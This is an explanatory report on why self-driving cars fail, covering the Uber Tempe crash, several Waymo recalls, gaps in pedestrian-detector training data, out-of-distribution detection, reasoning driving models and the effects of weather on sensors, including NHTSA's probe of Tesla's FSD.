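The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme the whole time. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

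The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Four nights later, police put an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the edge of the same road. A colleague driving the Volvo slowly towards the spot could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

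The NTSB also found that failings at Uber contributed to the crash. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Investigators attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated car testing. IEEE Spectrum reported that a state oversight committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

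Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for the gap in its software. Until autumn 2017 each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The division had no safety manager, and its head of operations was expected to do that job as well, despite having no experience of safety management.

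The Volvo also came with a factory-installed automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched this off whenever Uber's system took control of the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because braking gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard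 Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the NTSB that an operator inevitably loses vigilance after 72 routine laps of the same route, but finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB's own evidence supports his objection. It cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. A company that relies on a lone operator to catch what its software omits is therefore relying on a safeguard known to be weak. However, this operator was streaming a television programme, which was a deliberate choice that not every operator made.

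An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and either Volvo's braking system or driving software that allowed for people crossing the road might well have done so. The software's failure to allow for them was therefore not the only cause of Herzberg's death, but it made her safety depend on the operator, whom the company hardly supervised.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had changed its system so that it could predict that a pedestrian meant to cross outside a crosswalk. The system also kept an object's previous positions when the object's label changed, and used them in every new forecast.

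The first of these changes adds one item to a list of goals. The second covers many rare surprises, because it helps with anything that moves steadily while the system's label for it changes, such as a person in a wheelchair or a runaway shopping trolley.

Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to rank braking commands from the two companies' systems, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

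Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left, which prevented the collision. This shows that the changes addressed the known failure, but it is weaker evidence about other failures because Uber's engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was testing at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at 45 mph.

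More recent driverless cars do much better with pedestrians. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers have in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Newer cars also brake when a collision is unavoidable, whereas under Uber's 2018 rules, a car that could not stop in time would not brake hard. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

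Self-driving cars may still fail because they lose track of what happened a moment ago. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Something then briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision followed, which led to a recall that November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would normally remember the instruction even if a passing lorry hid the officer. If the car's software stopped acting on the signal once the officer was hidden, the fault resembles the discarded history in Tempe, although the car lost an instruction here rather than a path.

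### A towed truck and a wooden pole

A design can include a kind of object and still leave out one of the ways it moves. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car in that lane hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

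Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the formal notice to the US regulator, explains that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it stayed at an angle and never fell into line behind the tow truck. The software "may have incorrectly predicted" the pickup's motion. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the underlying assumption can only be inferred. Most likely, the software predicted that a towed vehicle would follow the vehicle towing it. If it predicted that the pickup would swing back into the central lane, it would also have predicted that the Waymo's own lane was about to clear.

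As in Tempe, the software mispredicted the object's path, and the planning stage relied on that prediction. Both cars ran the same software, so the second repeated the first one's error. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated its whole fleet by 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo calls the situation exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but both cars met it within minutes of each other because the same pickup was still on the road.

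The second recall concerned a stationary object, a telephone pole. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger entered an alley in Phoenix. Wooden telephone poles lined both sides, level with the road rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, according to The Robot Report. The car hit one of the poles at 8 mph as it pulled over. Nobody was hurt.

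Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for the crash to happen. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

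The notice does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A low score makes sense for a plastic bag or a twig, which a car shouldn't brake hard for. The software seems to have relied on the map to keep the car away from solid, permanent objects, on the assumption that a kerb or another hard edge would separate them from the road. That is usually true on a street, but ABC 17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* notes that the problem arose where there was no kerb or clear shoulder, as in an alley.

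In one respect this was closer to a malfunction than an omission, because Waymo's own specification called for a hard edge on the map near such poles, and the map did not comply. Waymo corrected the map and updated the software to improve the car's response to poles, so that a mistake in the map would no longer be enough to cause a crash. The recall covered all 672 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

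A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because of collisions with other fixed obstacles, namely chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 of these collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes them to the way the system detected the object or responded to it, so sensor limits, rather than a gap in the design, may have caused some of them. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had been investigating Waymo since May 2024 and was concerned that several collisions involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid. It closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the chain and gate recall among its reasons, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

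## What does a trained model do with things missing from its training data?

The Uber software that failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg used a fixed list of labels, none of which quite fitted a person pushing a bicycle. Most trained classifiers can likewise output only labels from a list their makers chose before training.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a confident label

Suppose a classifier has three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. For each object in a picture it calculates a score z for every class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

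probability of a class = e^z for that class ÷ the sum of e^z over all classes.

A model whose training pictures included no horses can give "cyclist" the highest score when someone rides a horse down the road, because the rider, like a cyclist, sits upright with bent legs.

| Class | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Cyclist | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |

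The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, so 93.6% means only that "cyclist" fits much better than "car" or "pedestrian", not that the object is likely to be a cyclist. A real cyclist with scores of 6, 7 and 10 would get exactly the same probabilities, because adding 5 to every score multiplies every e^z by the same number. The prediction stage would then forecast the movements of a bicycle, and would not account for an animal shying at a passing lorry.

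The software may also miss the horse altogether. Many detectors score each possible object separately for each class and discard it if its highest score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the horse scores 0.3 for "cyclist" and less for everything else, the detector doesn't report it. The car then depends on another part of the system, such as a lidar check for solid objects, to detect that something is there.

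Designers can add an "unknown" class, but they must train the model on examples of it, and the class will work best on unknown objects that resemble those examples. They must also decide what the car should do about an unknown object. Uber's software had an "other" class, but this didn't help Herzberg because the software treated objects in that class as stationary.

### What two public datasets leave out

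Researchers develop much of their driving software on a few public datasets, including the Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes. Waymo's original lidar labels cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The nuScenes list of labels is longer, but *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that the standard nuScenes benchmark for comparing detectors ignores some of those labels and merges others.

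| | Waymo's original labels | Standard nuScenes benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Child | No separate class | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Police officer | No separate class | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Pram | No separate class | Labelled but ignored |
| Debris | No class | Labelled but ignored |

A detector can get a good "pedestrian" score on nuScenes and still do badly on children, because most of the pedestrians in the dataset are adults. Waymo (2022) later added labels with 23 classes to 1,150 of its recordings. The systems in companies' own cars may use even longer lists of classes.

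Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, criticise driving datasets for not separating people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians. This criticism is fair for Waymo's four original classes and for the nuScenes benchmark, though the full nuScenes label set is more detailed. To fill the gap, they made a dataset of about 28,000 images. The dataset is limited because graduate students played all the parts in a single car park, and they may not move as experienced wheelchair users do.

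Adding a class to the list achieves little if the dataset has few examples of it. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* reports that detectors simply retrained on the longer nuScenes list scored 0.1 on both children and prams. The method in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) did much better by combining a lidar detector with a separate camera detector, scoring 45.4 on prams and 32.1 on children, but only 11.4 on debris.

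The same paper suggests a reason children remain difficult. In a camera image, a small child nearby looks much like a tall adult far away. More pictures of children would not remove that ambiguity, but accurate distance measurements would help.

### Detectors miss more children than adults

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often pedestrian detectors miss different groups of people. They took 8,311 street images from existing datasets, and two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult. The researchers left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, which left 591 children and 19,524 adults. They then ran eight detectors on the images and counted a person as missed unless the detector's box overlapped the correct box by more than half.

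| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| The same average, at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN, the best on adults | 5.1% | 26.6% |

Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children and adults than the average detector, but it still missed children about five times as often as adults. The average differences between men and women and between people with lighter and darker skin were small by comparison, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points. At night, though, six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

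An engineer who looked only at the overall miss rate would hardly notice the problem with children. Children made up 3% of the people in the images, so the overall rate was 24.3%, almost the same as for adults.

The shortage of children in training data may not be the main reason detectors miss them. Li and colleagues found that children take up less of the image than adults, and that the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the effect of size from that of scarcity. If size is the main cause, sharper cameras might help more than extra pictures of children.

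These figures also don't measure how often a self-driving car fails to detect a child. The detectors were research models working on single images, whereas a car photographs the same child many times as it approaches and usually has other sensors. Newer detectors still have uneven results, though. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12. Hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head, which matters because parked cars hide the lower body of anyone who steps out from between them.

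### Flagging what is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag unfamiliar objects without having to identify them. It scores how familiar each object is and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, but it can't distinguish the horse and rider from the real cyclist because both get 93.6%. Another score, the logarithm of the sum of e^z, keeps the information that softmax discards. This score is ln(158.5), or about 5.1, for the horse and rider and about 10.1 for the real cyclist, so a threshold of 7 would flag the horse and accept the cyclist.

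Engineers can also detect unfamiliar objects by distance. The network represents each object as a long list of numbers, and the detector measures how far that list is from those of the training examples. An object far from all of them is probably unfamiliar. But the network learned to produce these numbers to tell cars, pedestrians and cyclists apart. It never had to distinguish hooves from wheels, so the horse's numbers may be close to a cyclist's.

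Wherever engineers set the threshold, they trade missed objects against false alarms. Suppose a car passes 10,000 objects an hour, two of them unfamiliar. These settings are invented and are all for the same detector.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Familiar objects flagged | Unfamiliar objects missed per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 5% | 0.1 | 500 |
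| Medium | 80% | 1% | 0.4 | 100 |
| Low | 50% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar objects. On this road, a rate of 5% would mean a false alarm every seven seconds. At the low threshold, the detector misses half the unfamiliar objects, and ten of every eleven alarms are still false. The car can tolerate more false alarms if it slows slightly for each one rather than braking hard, and it can ignore any alarm that lasts only one image.

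A vision-language model, which describes pictures in words, avoids the fixed list. Its general training covers far more than traffic, so it may well be able to name a horse. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 1,000 images of rare road scenes, with objects such as geese and police officers. Each model had to list the noteworthy objects. A separate language model gave one point for each object the answer clearly identified and half a point for a vague mention.

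The best of the ten general models, InternVL3-8B, got 55.2% of the points. RecogDrive-8B, which its developers made by training InternVL3-8B further on driving data, got 41.3%. It answered traffic questions slightly better than the original, but it overlooked things such as kerbs and rocks that the original had recognised. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. All the models were small, with no more than about eight billion parameters. Larger ones would probably do better, but a car would need enough computing power to run them. However, the test has no penalty for false alarms, so a model could raise its score by listing everything in sight.

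### Reasoning models in rare scenes

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, which is meant to help them in scenes unlike their training examples.

In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one of these models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, on recordings from Northern Europe and India without any local training. It misread traffic lights, misjudged which road users mattered most and handled unpredictable behaviour badly. They also tested SAM3, a general model that outlines objects in images, on things that standard datasets under-represent. It failed to outline some emergency vehicles with regional designs and some road surfaces in bad weather.

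Yoo and colleagues call the failures systematic, but they give examples rather than rates, so their test doesn't show how often the failures occur. The cause is also uncertain, because the Northern European recordings were made in bad weather, which may explain failures there better than the region does.

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) spent two years recording KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 uncommon scenarios that include road closures, accidents, roadworks and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They measured how often the paths planned by ten reasoning models matched the steering and speed changes in the models' written reasoning. In one case, a model wrote that the car should slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of the lane was closed, but then planned a path straight ahead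 at the same speed.

In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, the planned path left out at least one stated action. This test is strict because a single mismatch counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14% of scenarios, but on average it carried out 56% of them.

Wagner and colleagues also scored the paths from 0 to 10, giving 10 to a path like an expert's, 4 to a safe path that ignores the route instruction, and 0 to a crash. They then removed the reasoning from four models built for driving. In a separate test, they ignored each model's planned path and used simple equations of motion to carry out the actions in its text.

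| Model | Scenarios with all stated actions carried out | Normal score | Score without reasoning | Score when following the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |

Three driving models without written reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52 on the same scenarios. Most of the reasoning models did better, but the text can't be the cause, since removing it changed their scores very little. Even when the researchers made the Alpamayo models produce nonsensical text, the planned paths stayed mostly sensible. The reasoning models' advantage may come from their broader training.

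For eight of the ten models, following the text gave a better result than the path the model had planned. For the two Alpamayo models, which drove best, it usually gave a worse one. Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a more trustworthy basis for checking a model than many people assume. That conclusion is too generous for accident investigation, because an investigator wants to know why the car did what it did, and a description of a better action it didn't take doesn't explain that.

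The scores are only a rough guide to how the models would drive, because they come from recordings in which other road users can't react to the planned path. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their scoring method and an interactive simulator.

### Finding or making the missing examples

A company with a fleet on the road may already have recordings of many rare scenes among its logs of ordinary driving. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of the robotaxi developer Motional for such scenes. They cut the logs into 30-second clips, and a vision-language model rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10. Human experts checked the clips that scored at least 5 and accepted 82% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips.

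A clip qualified only if something unusual changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule sensibly excludes an inflatable gorilla on a roof, but it may also exclude the most useful clips, in which the car should have reacted to something and didn't.

Searching logs also can't find enough examples of something the fleet has rarely encountered. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a truck carrying large trees, whose branches almost completely hide the truck from behind. They had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

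Cheng and colleagues therefore generated more clips of tree-hauling trucks with M4World, a model that produces multi-camera driving video with matching lidar scans. They first adapted the model by training it on a mixture of the few real clips and ordinary driving. They then generated 500 ten-second clips, added these to 50,000 real ones, and trained a detector on the combined set. For comparison, they trained another detector on the real clips alone.

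| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Average precision on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

This is a very large improvement from a 1% increase in the number of clips, and it did not worsen detection in ordinary driving scenes. However, the test set contained only 99 labelled appearances of tree-hauling trucks, of which the detector found 1 before and 69 after. Such trucks are rare in the logs, so the 99 appearances probably show only a handful of vehicles. The result is convincing only if Cheng and colleagues used different vehicles to adapt the generator.

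A greater limitation is that synthetic data can quickly repair an omission only after someone notices it, as someone had to with tree-hauling trucks. Synthetic data would be much more useful if the improvement spread to similar objects. Cheng and colleagues could check whether it does by testing the same detector on trucks hidden under hay or scrap metal.

### More data or better reasoning

Yoo and colleagues think the main obstacle is how the field collects and uses data. They found 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets between 2012 and 2026, covering nearly 50 countries, but most researchers still use a few datasets from a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Yoo and colleagues want researchers to pool the neglected datasets and choose what to record next based on where current models fail. They expect covering more places and situations to help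 a lot, though they don't claim that data alone will be enough.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that reasoning is replacing perception as the main bottleneck. In their example, a car should slow down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow, even though no sensor has detected one. They think large language models can supply this kind of common sense, but admit that slow reasoning conflicts with the need to control a vehicle within milliseconds.

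The nuReasoning experiments allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Huang and colleagues trained the same driving model in three ways, tested each version on their rare scenes, and scored its planned paths from 0 to 100.

| Training | Score on rare scenes |
|---|---|
| An existing driving dataset, NAVSIM | 52.63 |
| Rare scenes from Motional's logs | 64.98 |
| The same rare scenes with reasoning labels | 73.09 |

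The reasoning labels describe where things are, explain the driver's decision and assess what would have happened if the car had done something else. Training on rare scenes added about 12 points, and the labels added another 8. The 12-point gain probably overstates the effect of rarity itself, because the training and test clips came from the same fleet, while NAVSIM's recordings differ from the test clips in sensors as well as content. The 8-point gain is firmer evidence that the labels help, since nothing else changed.

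The model gained those 8 points without writing out any reasoning as it drove. Huang and colleagues also built a version that did, using only the labels that explain decisions. It took 1.7 seconds to plan a path instead of 0.2 and scored slightly worse, at 70.23 against 70.91. At 45 mph, a car travels about 34 metres in 1.7 seconds. For now, reasoning seems more useful as training data than as something a car does while driving, so the two positions are less opposed than they first appear.

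The forgetting that Mao and colleagues measured is a problem for both. Training on more driving data can weaken the general knowledge that reasoning depends on, and the size of the loss seems to depend on how varied the data is. RecogDrive-8B, which was trained on 13 datasets, kept about three quarters of its original model's score on rare objects, while a model trained on one dataset kept 36% of its original model's score. The two started from different general models, so the comparison is loose. Mao and colleagues also designed a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds small specialised parts to it. With this method, another model's score on rare objects fell from 36.8% to 29.0%, compared with 23.6% after ordinary training.

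## Why do bad weather and poor visibility cause failures?

Fog keeps some light from reaching a car's camera. More training pictures can help a model recognise a pedestrian in fog, but they can't restore that missing light. Bad weather also changes the road by covering it with ice or deep water. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study of driving limits that adapt to conditions, describes how bad weather reduces both what a car can detect and how well it handles. According to the paper's review of earlier research, field trials consistently identify this combination as a main barrier to using self-driving cars outside fair weather.

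### What weather does to the sensors

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Fog scatters some of that light away and adds a grey haze. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but each pulse must cross the fog twice, out and back. Radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and they pass through fog with little loss.

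| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range | Hardly affected |
| Rain | Loses contrast; drops blur the lens | Gets fewer echoes from objects | Hardly affected |
| Falling snow | Loses contrast and lane markings | Gets false echoes from snowflakes | Less affected |
| Low sun | Parts of the image turn white | Some extra noise | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Dim, noisy image | Unaffected | Unaffected |

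*ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar gives only coarse information about shape. Radar may detect something 60 metres ahead without showing whether it is a person or a bin.

When fog reduces visibility to 100 metres, a dark object at that distance keeps only 5% of its normal contrast against the sky. Because e⁻³ is about 5%, an object d metres away keeps e^(−3d/100) of its contrast. A lidar pulse travels to the object and back, so the fog leaves roughly e^(−6d/100) of its echo.

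| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Lidar can detect very faint echoes, so these figures don't mean that it does worse than a camera. But both sensors lose distant objects first, and a fast-moving car needs to detect those early.

*RADE-Net* (2026) compared detectors that use different sensors. In normal weather, those with lidar did best because lidar measurements are dense and accurate. In fog, rain, sleet and snow, their performance fell drastically, and the study's own radar-only detector beat them in almost every category of bad weather. All the detectors that used radar alone or with a camera did notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. Bad weather doesn't make radar work better, so the bad-weather recordings probably contained easier scenes, such as emptier roads. If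 so, the comparison understates how much the weather harmed lidar. The radar detector also had trouble telling saloon cars from buses and trucks because they all reflect radio waves in a similar way.

### Why several sensors help only if they fail differently

Suppose a camera misses 1% of objects in clear weather and 50% in fog, and it is foggy 10% of the time. Overall, the camera misses 5.9% of objects. Engineers add a second sensor that also misses 5.9% overall, and the car reacts if either one detects an object.

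| Added sensor | Misses in clear weather | Misses in fog | Objects that both sensors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar that fails in the same fog | 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Radar that works equally well in any weather | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.35% |

The lidar and the radar in this invented example are equally good on their own, but the car with radar misses only a seventh as many objects as the car with lidar. Multiplying the overall miss rates (5.9% × 5.9%) gives the correct combined miss rate for the car with radar, but a figure that is far too low for the car with lidar.

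Real combinations of sensors can work fairly well. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) cites a 2020 system that scored 76.69 in heavy fog using an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera emits a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which excludes most of the glare from nearer fog.

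Simulations can exaggerate the benefit of radar. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bad weather mainly affects the cameras, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026). The study added the effects of rain and fog to the lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, because it lacked a validated model of how radar degrades. That choice is reasonable, since the study cites real-world tests that found only negligible effects on radar. Still, any advantage radar shows in such a simulation comes partly from the assumption that weather doesn't affect it.

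Wet snow can also cover every sensor at once, even if the sensors use different kinds of waves. Waymo heats its sensors and cleans them automatically to keep them clear, according to its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025).

### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. The argument for using only cameras is mainly about cost. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla as betting that this will make large robotaxi fleets more affordable.

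When it made the change, Tesla added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects this software is defective. It began investigating in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

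The driver is a weaker safeguard in poor visibility than in clear weather, because human eyes depend on the same visible light as the cameras. A careful driver can still slow down in fog, but may not realise that the fog is impairing the software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, raises this concern about the nine crashes. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether various public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

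Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says it has eliminated the glare problem with "direct photon counting", a new way of using the camera signal. Even if that works for glare, it can't recover light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

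To judge from nine crashes how dangerous the software is, we would need to know how many miles people drove with it in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from consistently identifying all such crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. The investigation appears to have remained open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

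NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", along with the messages and tests behind it. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but only the contents could show whether Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

### How a car can detect that conditions are outside its limits

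Waymo enforces its weather limits by monitoring forecasts, alerts and live conditions and adjusting its service in response, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). But a forecast for a whole city can fail to show fog in one valley.

The car can also measure conditions itself. If its map shows a large building 150 metres ahead and the lidar gets no echo from it, something is reducing the lidar's range. If the wheels turn faster than the car is moving, they are slipping. Waymo says its cars slow down and adjust their acceleration and braking when they detect less grip, and that they share their measurements with the rest of the local fleet.

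Counting the objects the car detects is less reliable, because the count can be zero both when the road is empty and when fog hides the traffic.

Engineers can instead train a model to recognise bad visibility, but its training data can also have gaps. A model trained on many images of fog but few of airborne dust may classify a dusty image as clear. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train and test its detection software. It also asked for the thresholds that trigger an alert and details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms.

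Fog limits are especially hard to set because there is no obvious density at which driving becomes unsafe. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that perception got steadily worse as fog density increased from zero to about 67%. Fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect of the weather factors it examined.

The acceptable density also depends on speed and grip. A car travelling at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a needs to detect an obstacle at a distance of at least

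d = vt + v²/2a.

The distances below are based on a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow.

| Speed | Dry road | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 52 m |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 111 m |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 226 m |

A rule that cars may drive whenever they can detect obstacles 100 metres away would therefore be too strict at 30 mph on a dry road and too lax at 65 mph on snow. Limits that change with the conditions, as in *VLM-CASE*, make more sense than a fixed limit. But the car still has to estimate how far away it could detect an obstacle it hasn't detected yet, and that distance is shorter for a person in dark clothes than for a lorry with its lights on.

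Fog also varies along a road. If a car had to stop at 99 metres of visibility and could restart at 101, it might stop and start repeatedly. Operators can set the two thresholds further apart, and they can stop accepting new trips well before they have to end current ones. They need that margin because a car must reach a safe place to stop while visibility is still good enough to drive.

### A car that detected a flood and drove into it

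A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

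Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, and left the field for the cause blank. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most standing water is harmless. Slowing down also helps in many uncertain situations because it gives the sensors more time. It helps much less with a flood, because a slower car may still be unable to tell how deep the water is, and deep water can carry it away at any speed.

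Waymo had reason to expect trouble with floods, so flooding was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448. Government Technology reports that Waymo cars had already become stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers aboard, including during a storm the previous September that led to a three-day pause. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect* also reports two flash flood warnings in the San Antonio area on the day of the accident.

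The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, including those in every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but didn't change how they would respond to one.

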